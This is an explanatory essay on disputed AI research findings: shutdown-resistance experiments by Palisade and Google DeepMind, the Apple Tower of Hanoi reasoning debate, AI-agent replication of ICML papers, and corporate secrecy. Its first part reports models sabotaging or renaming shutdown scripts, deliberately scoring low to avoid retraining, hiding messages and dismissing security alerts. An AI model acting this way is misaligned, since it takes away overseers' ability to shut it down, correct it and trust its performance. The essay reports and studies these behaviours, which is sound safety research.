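| Shutdown notice partway through the maths | 7% | What does the model do without guidance? |
| Advance warning and an instruction to comply | 84% | Is it enough to say that the user wants the shutdown? |
| Shutdown has explicit priority over everything else | 100% | Did the remaining failures come from unclear priorities? |
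| The same, but a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% | Does a greater threat bring the resistance back? |
| Shutdown notice after the maths is finished | 100% | Does resistance depend on an unfinished task? |

Gemini often tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the script, so the 7% does not mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of trials. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but some were more serious, including attempts to rename the shutdown script or make it unusable.

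Gemini's written reasoning suggested why it did not always comply at once after an advance warning. Whenever it did not, the reasoning mentioned a need to finish the maths or avoid losing progress. In 89% of these cases, the reasoning also raised the question of whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably treat the announcement as another puzzle.

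The last condition is the best evidence against a survival drive. In it, the shutdown still ends the model's session but no longer prevents the model from finishing its work, and the resistance disappears. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a mild preference for survival could still exist, because following instructions might outweigh it.

Palisade's results are also consistent with such a preference. When its researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would "never run again", resistance rose substantially in every model they tested. The threat in Google DeepMind's test had no effect, but the researchers paired it with an explicit statement that shutdown had priority. A threat may therefore increase resistance only when the instructions leave the model some choice. Palisade's researchers considered their warning particularly unrealistic and thought the models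 had probably recognised it as fiction.

### Two versions of a clear instruction

The different measures explain some of the apparent conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown in all of Palisade's early trials but in only 84% of Google DeepMind's. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so a model that looked around before accepting the shutdown would pass its test but fail Google DeepMind's.

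However, a stricter measure should find more failures, so it cannot explain why Google DeepMind eliminated resistance and Palisade did not. The wording of the prompts is a better explanation. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than the team's own prompts. Google DeepMind had instructed the model to keep requesting problems after the shutdown notice, because Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Palisade's strictest prompt gave shutdown priority but did not specify what the model should do next.

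In a one-week project published by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, a participant reproduced both results on a small scale. The participant first ran Palisade's code on o4-mini with the instruction in the system prompt. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 trials, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, it never resisted in another 100 trials. The participant had changed the system prompt, the user's message and the way the questions were framed, so the result does not show which change mattered.

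A commenter on Palisade's July post also reran the experiment, on the theory that these models behave as if a hidden grader were scoring them. The commenter's prompt said that a model would earn points for the maths unless it received a shutdown notice, and after that only for shutting down. Resistance fell to 0 in 100 trials for both o3 and o4-mini, and to 1 in 100 for codex-mini. When the commenter added a line like the "never run again" warning, no model resisted in more than 2 of 100 trials. The o3 result is the fairest test because the commenter had refined the prompt on the other two models.

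These samples are too small to rule out rare resistance. A model that resists 2% of the time, as Grok 4 did under Palisade's strictest wording, has about a 13% chance of showing no resistance in 100 trials ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$).

In May 2026, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said on *All Compute Is Food*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the group had also tested Google DeepMind's exact prompts and that some models still resisted shutdown. He did not name the models there or say how often they resisted. His claim does not necessarily contradict Google DeepMind's findings, which covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. Palisade may have seen resistance in other models, and Grok 4 is an obvious candidate.

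### Misunderstanding or disregard

Palisade thinks the most likely cause is reinforcement learning, which may teach models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions carefully. Ladish complained that Google DeepMind had considered only a survival drive and confusion, leaving out this third possibility. But the DeepMind team had also attributed the resistance to Gemini trying to finish what it took to be its main task.

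They dispute whether the models understood that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority. Ladish believes that the models usually did and resisted anyway, but would accept being wrong if they turned out to be merely confused. When Palisade asked models to repeat their instructions and explain their actions, some correctly repeated the instruction to allow shutdown and then reported doing the opposite. The researchers noted that models often explain their own behaviour inaccurately, so these answers are weak evidence about what the models understood when they acted.

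Google DeepMind had better evidence about Gemini because its team could read the reasoning that came before each action, whereas OpenAI does not show outsiders o3's full reasoning. Gemini may have been confused, while o3 may have understood the instruction but disregarded it.

The success of clearer instructions in reducing shutdown resistance is consistent with both confusion and a strong habit of finishing tasks. A better explanation should help a confused model, and a more forceful instruction might outweigh the habit. Because both accounts predict less resistance, researchers cannot choose between them by rewording the same prompt.

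### When finishing a task counts as self-preservation

Some people think the motive matters less than the behaviour. They draw on instrumental convergence, the theory that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay on, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the maths experiment showed exactly this reasoning. In the commenter's view, the model acted against the shutdown because being shut down would prevent it from doing its task.

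One of the DeepMind researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow version of instrumental convergence from a general one. In the narrow version, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the task the model has just been given. In the general version, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself across situations. The researcher thought that instruction-following and the narrow version explained all the results, and so no longer considered the experiment evidence for the general version.

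The commenter did not think the danger required a lasting wish to survive. A model could receive a different goal in every conversation and work out each time that staying on would help it achieve that goal. The researcher was less worried, because people who can set a model's goal in plain language can also tell it that allowing shutdown always takes priority. The commenter expected such instructions to block one unwanted behaviour at a time, and the underlying reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

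Much of this disagreement is empirical. Researchers can test whether a general instruction works in situations its author did not foresee, and whether longer training makes models harder to interrupt. Palisade points out in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* that models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world, and researchers can also test how models handle these. Google DeepMind agrees that this is a legitimate concern but classes it as an accident risk, where neither the user nor the model intends harm.

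The remaining dispute is over the word "self-preservation", and no experiment can settle it. A formal definition does not necessarily help either. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) defines self-preservation as a model's tendency to resist shutdown or modification "even when doing so conflicts with its assigned objective". In Palisade's experiment, resistance helped the model meet one assigned objective but violated another.

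The term "self-preservation" can still mislead, because it suggests that a model would resist shutdown even with no task left to finish. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with human intentions, to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the earlier researchers relied too much on anecdotes and attributed too many human traits to the animals. Some later work on shutdown is more careful. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a model's choice to keep running as "self-preservation-like" but says that the choice does not demonstrate a motive or intention.

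### Better tests of motive

Palisade itself wrote in its December 2025 fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, that behavioural research mostly shows that a model *can* act in a certain way under certain conditions. Several 2026 proposals try to learn more by changing one feature of a situation and measuring how the behaviour changes.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) uses shutdown as an example. If a model interferes with shutdown to preserve itself, it should do so more often when interference would work than when it would make no difference. If it interferes equally often in both cases, it probably does so for another reason. Counting how often a model interferes, without comparing the two cases, cannot distinguish these explanations.

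The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, applied this approach to 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, collecting more than 600,000 samples. The misbehaviour included hiding messages and dismissing security alerts. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve its purpose had only a small effect on how often it occurred, which is some evidence that the models were not strongly motivated by consequences. But the cues about whether it would work were subtle, and the models may have missed them. Giving a model a goal, or putting it in conflict with its users' goals, had more consistent effects than threatening to replace or restrict it. This fits a drive to pursue goals better than a drive to survive, though the scenarios did not include Palisade's shutdown test.

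Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that researchers who keep adjusting a scenario that threatens a model until it misbehaves may have tuned the scenario to an accidental weakness. Almost any change would then reduce the misbehaviour, so a reduction after removing the threat would not show that the threat caused it. The same caution applies to a prompt that researchers revise until a model complies. Google DeepMind partly addressed this by trying the prompts it had developed for Gemini on o3 and o4-mini.

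Migliarini and colleagues removed the unfinished task. They showed 23 models performance figures for an existing AI system and a slightly better replacement, and asked which to use. Each model answered twice with the same figures, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate was the share of scenarios in which a model favoured itself both times. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and most models exceeded 40%.

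These rates are hard to attribute to a wish to survive. A replacement that is not yet in use has no position to preserve, so when it argues for its own installation, it may be taking the side it was given. The test shows that an assigned role can sway a model's judgement, but it does not distinguish loyalty to the role from a preference for continuing to exist.

Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, recommend making the user's intent clear, avoiding hints that encourage the bad behaviour and keeping the situation realistic. They tested whether models would deliberately fail arithmetic questions after reading that a score above 50% would lead to retraining instead of release. DeepSeek's R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of trials. According to its reasoning, it had often interpreted the researchers' talk of releasing it as a request to score low.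 Two clearer versions of the test reduced the rate of these low scores to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to R1's normal failure rate. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero, but the researchers could not check its full reasoning.

Gerson and Aditya also attributed Palisade's result to unclear instructions, two months before Ladish rejected that explanation on the podcast. *Model Incrimination*, a paper for ICML 2026, sets a higher standard. It uses a model's written reasoning to suggest explanations, then tests them by changing the environment. It relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody can observe the model's true motive directly.

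The most useful experiments on shutdown resistance would separate the end of the task from the end of the model's session. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the resistance.

| Situation | Unclear instructions | Drive to finish tasks | Drive to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown during the task, with clear priority | Complies | May resist | May resist |
| Shutdown after the task | Complies | Complies | May resist |
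| Clear order to abandon the task, but no shutdown | Complies | May resist | Complies |

Google DeepMind's result for shutdown after the task is evidence against a strong survival drive in the three models it tested. Ordering o3 to abandon its task would help distinguish Palisade's explanation from Google DeepMind's, because Ladish expects o3 to ignore limits on its task whether or not they involve shutdown. If o3 could state the order correctly beforehand and still kept working, confusion would be a poor explanation. If it stopped every time, Palisade's explanation would be hard to defend.

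The wider dispute about instrumental convergence needs a different test. Researchers could write one general instruction that human control comes before any task, then try it in many situations it does not mention, including some where fine-tuning has given the model a competing goal. If models reliably obeyed the instruction, the results would support the DeepMind researcher's confidence in written limits. If each new situation needed its own correction, the commenter would have the stronger case, even if researchers never found a model that treated survival as an end in itself.

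## How machine learning checks its own claims

Most checking in machine learning is informal. Someone doubts a published result, reruns part of the work and posts the outcome. One such dispute began in June 2025 over language models that failed at puzzles. Others had confirmed the main failure by July, but researchers were still proposing new explanations for it in 2026. Meanwhile, conferences and companies have tried to make checking more systematic, partly by assigning it to AI agents.

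### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, each smaller than the one below it. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $N$ disks, the player moves the top $N-1$ out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the $N-1$ on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has $2^N - 1$ moves.

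In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The team chose puzzles because it could increase the difficulty step by step without changing the rules. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks and soon fell to nearly zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Including a procedure for solving the puzzle in the prompt did not help, even though the models then only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning abilities that generalize beyond a certain complexity.

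### Output limits and impossible puzzles

An obvious alternative explanation is that the models ran out of tokens. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. Apple's team had allowed its main models up to 64,000 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the answer | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
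| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model with this output limit could have written out the 15-disk solution, so failing at that size doesn't show whether it can reason. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks when they revised their paper. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the solution takes up only 4% of the limit.

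Lawsen's comment, most of which the AI model Claude Opus wrote, first explained the collapse by assuming that a model has to write out the full list of moves at every step of its reasoning. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a model would run out of space at about seven disks, where the collapse began. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the revised comment, Lawsen accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Lawsen kept the same conclusion but dropped the calculation that had matched the collapse.

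One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long", which was some evidence for early stopping. However, stopping early would leave an incomplete list of moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found illegal ones. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The result also has limited relevance, because programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks and a model can know the procedure without being able to carry it out. Apple had already separated knowing the procedure from carrying it out by testing models with the procedure in the prompt.

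Lawsen's best objection concerned another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple's team tested such cases and counted the models' answers as failures. The team later dropped these cases but kept its conclusion, because most models had already failed with three pairs, a case that takes only 11 trips.

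The comment spread widely as a serious rebuttal. The news site The Decoder then reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. In a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Lawsen said he had intended it as obvious satire, but it had turned out to be indistinguishable from work that people submit in earnest. Its objection about the boat was still correct, so dismissing the whole comment as a joke would also have been a mistake.

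### A replication with mixed results

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-limit explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. If long answers were the problem, this should have solved it. According to The Decoder's summary, the method worked reasonably well up to seven disks and failed from eight. A later study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), tested whole solutions with up to eight disks and found that models never cut their answers short. These results are good evidence that output limits did not cause the collapse at eight disks.

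The results on River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. These versions are easier than they sound because one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time, without separating an actor from their agent. That takes $2 \times 100 - 3 = 197$ trips, all following the same pattern. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three, and few sequences of trips solve them. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

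The researchers attributed Apple's bad results on this puzzle to the impossible versions. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the models Apple tested had already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved. The replication also used Gemini, which Apple had not tested and which may be better at this puzzle.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues agreed with Apple that the models really did fail at the Tower of Hanoi, and not only because of output limits, but they did not agree that this revealed a general inability to reason. They described the models as running a partly random search tuned by reinforcement learning, and called the question of reasoning "far from settled".

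### How small errors could look like a collapse

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed that language models apply the right method to repetitive tasks but make small errors that add up. At each step, a model should attend to a few relevant tokens and ignore the rest. If it gives the irrelevant ones slightly too much weight, the error grows with the length of the text, and the model picks a wrong token once the error passes a threshold.

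Suppose the error can point in $q$ directions and its size in each, $E_i$, is random with a spread proportional to the length of the task, $c$. The accuracy is the probability that the total error stays below the threshold $\tau$:

$$a = P(E_1^2 + \dots + E_q^2 < \tau^2).$$

When $q = 2$, their formula simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)},$$

where $r$ measures how noisy the model is. The table applies this to the Tower of Hanoi, taking $c$ as the number of moves and using an invented value of $r = 0.0001$.

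| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1% |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, accuracy falls from near-perfect to near-zero as a few disks are added, although the model doesn't change at any particular puzzle size. The drop looks sudden mainly because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves required.

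Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models an explicit rule for choosing each move and labelled the disks in random order, so a memorised solution would not work. The models showed the same collapse as in Apple's study, and the formula fitted it well.

A good fit is weaker evidence because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task. A different assumption about how errors grow fitted about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspected that the model was switching between methods, and the formula worked when they forced it to use only one.

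Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit carried a label that made it easier to find. Flash was then more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt, as we would expect if poor attention causes the errors. But they did not run this kind of test on the Tower of Hanoi. The Spanish replication also fits their explanation somewhat poorly, because errors that build up over a long text should matter less when each request is short.

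*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) argues that genuine reasoning should decline gradually as puzzles get harder, and that an abrupt collapse in accuracy suggests shallow pattern matching. It also estimates the chance of solving a puzzle as $p^L$, where $p$ is the chance of getting one step right and $L$ is the number of steps. If $p = 0.99$, a model solves the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks (31 steps) and 8% of the time with eight (255 steps). The paper's own formula therefore predicts a steep fall for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, whatever method it uses.

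Their results are more useful as a record of what newer models can do. They tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. By level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. GPT-5 Pro reached the highest level on a checker-jumping puzzle, and both it and Gemini 3 Pro did well at every level of River Crossing. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the level 6 Rubik's Cubes. Models still failed on harder versions in April 2026, but where they failed varied so much by model and puzzle that no particular number of disks looks like a fundamental limit.

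### What to call the failure

Part of the dispute was about the word "reasoning". In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR warned against drawing broad conclusions from such puzzles. According to The Decoder, he thought that writing a program instead of listing thousands of moves showed good judgement, and he asked why anyone should assess a language model without the tools chatbots normally have.

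Shojaee and colleagues replied that a teacher who sets an integration problem already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method, so using software to produce the answer would defeat the purpose. Both positions are reasonable because one concerns what a model can do unaided and the other concerns what a system built around it can do.

*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a critique of language models in Communications of the ACM, welcomed Apple's results but conceded that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks. Failing at that size therefore doesn't prove that a system cannot reason. Nearly everyone in the dispute could accept the more defensible claim that these models were unreliable at carrying out long procedures.

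### The earlier record

Systematic replication in machine learning used to depend on a few determined people. In 2019 Edward Raff reported that he had tried to reimplement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without using their authors' code, and had succeeded with 63.5% of them. That figure measures how often papers describe their methods well enough for someone else to rebuild them. One person's failure to rebuild a method does not prove that the paper's result was wrong.

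Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied data leakage, which occurs when information from the test data gets into training and makes a model seem to predict better than it can. Rerunning a study's code does not reveal leakage because it reproduces the same inflated scores. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that earlier reviews had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected it in studies that predicted civil wars, complex models did no better than a much older statistical method.

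### 2,226 papers in 19 days

AI agents have made such checks much easier. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, the AI company Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, ran a public drive to reproduce papers from the ICML 2026 conference. Participants gave a coding agent a paper, and the agent picked out the paper's main claims, ran experiments and published a logbook. An automated judge then checked the logbook (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026).

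*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the organisers' post by Abid, counts 1,221 participants, 6,816 logbooks and 35,908 claims. The categories in the table overlap, and the numbers marked "about" are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Result | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 2,226 | 100% |
| At least one claim verified | About 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
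| At least one claim falsified or contested | About 512 | 23% |
| Independent teams reached conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

An ICML paper counts toward the 23% if a single claim fails in one logbook, and some of the supposed falsifications turned out to be wrong, so the figure is not the share of papers that are wrong. Many attempts were inconclusive because the code or data was missing or the test was too small, so the 12% does not mean that the other 88% failed.

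The agents found real problems. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a training objective that differed between a paper and its code, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the meaningless tokens that fill out short texts. By the time of the post, authors had confirmed several findings and begun corrections.

These are mostly errors that a test can establish using little compute. One counterexample refutes a theorem, and comparing a formula with the code needs no expensive hardware. In *Falsification logbook*, an agent tested six claims from a paper on relational reasoning and rejected them all, using only arithmetic on the paper's own tables. For example, the paper reported a 45% drop in performance, but the agent calculated about 35%. If the agent is right, the paper needs correcting, but the models in the study may still be bad at relational reasoning.

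Scaled-down experiments are much weaker evidence. Many participants had little money for computing, and Hugging Face had given out all 750 of its $20 credits by the third day. A small model won't show effects that appear only in large models, and the effects it does show may disappear at a larger scale. Short runs can also miss failures that take time to appear, as happened with some of the counterexamples Abid describes.

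The substitute test may not address the original claim. The logbook *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* tested whether an existing model solved more of ten problems when allowed several attempts. Its author argued that this was a fair stand-in for claims about better accuracy, since it required no training or access to weights. But the test cannot show whether a new training method works, because nobody trained a model with it.

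### How far to trust an AI replicator

The drive's best evidence about reliability is that independent teams disagreed about 242 papers, 11% of the total. Only papers with at least two attempts could produce a disagreement, so the rate among those papers is higher than 11% if any paper had only one. Some disagreements may come from different scales or settings rather than mistakes. The automated judge does not remove this uncertainty, because it assessed the agents' accounts of their experiments without repeating the experiments. A bias in the judge could also affect every verdict in the same direction. Hugging Face (2026) says that the organisers checked the prizewinners themselves.

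More controlled tests use papers whose contents experts have already examined. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues had agents reproduce the work in 20 ICML 2024 papers from scratch and graded the attempts against detailed checklists. In the original 2025 tests, the best agent averaged 21%, with credit for partial work. Agents have improved greatly since then, so this score is not an estimate of what they can do now.

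Users who cannot get a paper's code to work often complain on GitHub. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses those complaints to test whether an agent can spot the same obstacles. This takes much less work than writing checklists, but it covers only obstacles that someone noticed and reported. A subtle case of leakage may go unreported because the code still runs.

### Credit for refuting a claim

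Agents reduce the work of checking, but they don't remove the other reasons people avoid it. In a 2025 paper, *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argued that machine-learning conferences barely reward researchers for correcting published work. Conferences also cannot force anyone to withdraw a flawed paper, and most have no official way to attach a criticism to one. One researcher found that a new training method had looked good only because its developers had set up the older method badly, but never wrote a paper about it, saying that it would not be valued.

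A published refutation may also get little attention. Nakkiran's reply to Ilyas and colleagues about adversarial examples has about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised, according to *Position*. The ratio is only a rough measure of influence, since the original paper also introduced a theory that others could build on.

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track at major conferences, with peer review and some role for the criticized authors. They avoided the word "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and technically correct while the story told about it is misleading. Their example was the alarming forecasts about model collapse.

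That example also shows a weakness of the proposal. Several of its authors had taken one side in the model collapse debate, and a track named for refutations might make a disagreement over definitions look like a victory for that side. The proposal also depends on peer review, although the paper itself criticizes conferences for having too few qualified reviewers and too little time. People can at least spend longer preparing a critique than a conference review, but reviewers still have to judge it.

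Rewards for finding errors can also encourage false accusations. The ICML drive offered $500 for the best falsification or negative result, and some of the claimed falsifications failed review. This is a good reason to check refutations as carefully as the papers they dispute.

NeurIPS, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, has adopted a milder version of the idea. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes the long-running Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track in 2026. The track accepts studies that confirm earlier results as well as those that fail to reproduce them, and it accepts studies that use AI to replicate papers. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept each paper, which gives reviewers more time than a conference would.

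The track will include replications in the conference, which runs from 6 to 13 December 2026 in Sydney, but the papers will not appear in the main proceedings. It also covers only claims published since 2025, so challenges to the 2018 explanation of texture bias or the 2019 paper on adversarial examples would not qualify. Researchers who overturn an explanation years after it was published may therefore have to publish elsewhere.

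### Why explanations take longer to check

An agent can check a published result by rerunning the experiment and comparing its number with the one in the paper. An explanation has no such standard to check against, so someone has to think of a rival explanation and then find a test that decides between the two.

Bayes' theorem makes the difference precise. If $A$ and $B$ are rival explanations and $D$ is a result, then

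$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The first fraction on the right compares how strongly each explanation predicted the result. If both predicted it equally strongly, the fraction is 1 and the result doesn't change their relative odds. Repeating the experiment a thousand times would make us more confident that the result is real, but it still wouldn't change those odds.

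Shojaee and colleagues at Apple and Raju and Netrapalli both gave models explicit instructions for solving the Tower of Hanoi, and both found that the models still collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that models are bad at following logical steps, while Raju and Netrapalli took it as evidence that small errors accumulate. The experiment had in effect been replicated, but the disagreement remained. Asking for a few moves at a time was more informative, because the models should have succeeded if output limits were the problem, and they failed. Retests of emergent misalignment also confirmed the behaviour well before researchers agreed on its cause.

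A more decisive experiment on the Tower of Hanoi would apply the labelling trick from multiplication to the disks and pegs. If labels that make the current position easier to find let a model solve puzzles with several more disks, poor attention would be the better explanation. *LEAD* (2026) has models write down the position after every move, which could also help by distinguishing wrong moves from right moves recorded incorrectly. If models mostly chose wrong moves from correctly recorded positions, and labels made no difference, Apple's explanation would look considerably stronger.

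## How commercial secrecy affects agreement

Anyone who can query a language model can test it on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but to find out why a commercial model failed, researchers often need records that only its developer has. Developers withhold several kinds of records, each needed for a different test.

### What outsiders cannot test

| What the company withholds | Test that outsiders cannot run | Example |
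|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search for the suspected examples, or retrain without them | The highly rated answers behind text-davinci-002 |
| Training methods | Retrain with and without one step | The thumbs-up reward in the flattering GPT-4o update |
| Weights | Switch a suspected mechanism on and off | GPT-3's "newcom" responses to glitch tokens |
| Usage logs | Check whether the failure follows a setting or a type of request | Goblins under the Nerdy personality |
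| Internal test results | Check whether the explanation failed other tests, or when in training the failure appeared | OpenAI's pre-release tests of the GPT-4o update |
| Retired models | Run any new test, or even repeat an old one | OpenAI's Codex models |

Missing test results cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a company tests a wrong explanation in 20 unrelated ways, and each test has a 5% chance of supporting it by luck. The chance that at least one test supports it is

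$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

If a company runs 20 tests of a false explanation and publishes only the one that supports it, outsiders will see what looks like good evidence. The company may be acting honestly, since its staff may think the other 19 tests were badly designed.

When a company retires a model, researchers can no longer run any tests on it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave about three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a set of models that wrote code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the researchers who studied data leakage, noted that about a hundred academic papers had used it. Without the models, nobody could have reproduced those results, even with the original code and data. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access, but they still needed the company's permission to repeat the work.

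One of the Codex models, code-davinci-002, was also the base model for text-davinci-002. Comparing the two was the most direct way for outsiders to check whether instruction training had caused the repetitive text. The withdrawal of the Codex models therefore affected the dispute over that text, although the dispute was unrelated to writing code.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how many of 100 kinds of information they publish about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls this drop significant. The 2025 average is close to the 37 recorded in the first edition, in 2023.

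The range of companies' transparency scores has widened. In 2023, the highest scores were between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

The fall from 58 to 40 is not a direct comparison, because the 2025 edition added questions and companies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* records that seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, while the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company that submits its own report can disclose things that the researchers would not have found.

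The scores most relevant to explaining failures are the "upstream" ones, which cover what goes into a model, such as its training data and computing power. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many upstream points as the other nine, which include the developers of the most popular chatbots. Outsiders know the least about how these developers trained their models, whose failures attract the most attention.

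Some laboratories have also become more selective about publishing their research. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. In December 2025, WIRED reported in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Both articles relied heavily on unnamed sources.

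A six-month embargo would have left outsiders without OpenAI's persona account of emergent misalignment for most of 2025. Selective publication could do more lasting harm than a delay if companies tend to hold back results that make their products look bad, because the published research would then favour some explanations over others.

### Why secrecy can slow agreement or speed it up

Secrecy slows agreement when it prevents a decisive test or leaves a false assumption uncorrected, such as the belief that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF.

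Yet people may also agree quickly about a failure that only one company can investigate, such as the GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering. OpenAI explained that failure quickly because it had the records, which it would have had even if it had made them public. Secrecy itself speeds agreement only by preventing disagreement, which leaves people to take the company's account on trust.

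Companies mainly cite security, privacy and competition as reasons for withholding information. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes some details of its safety work could help malicious actors and others, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic also withholds customer data from outside assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company is especially protective of its models' architecture because assessors may also work for other companies.

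These reasons are stronger for some records than for others. Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations, but OpenAI could report what share of goblin mentions came from Nerdy without exposing any user. Security justifies withholding a working attack method, but seldom the number of times a test failed. Competition is the hardest reason to assess. It applies most strongly to training methods, which outsiders need to know for many causal tests, and a company could use it as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

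### Claude's break-ins: misconfiguration or misalignment

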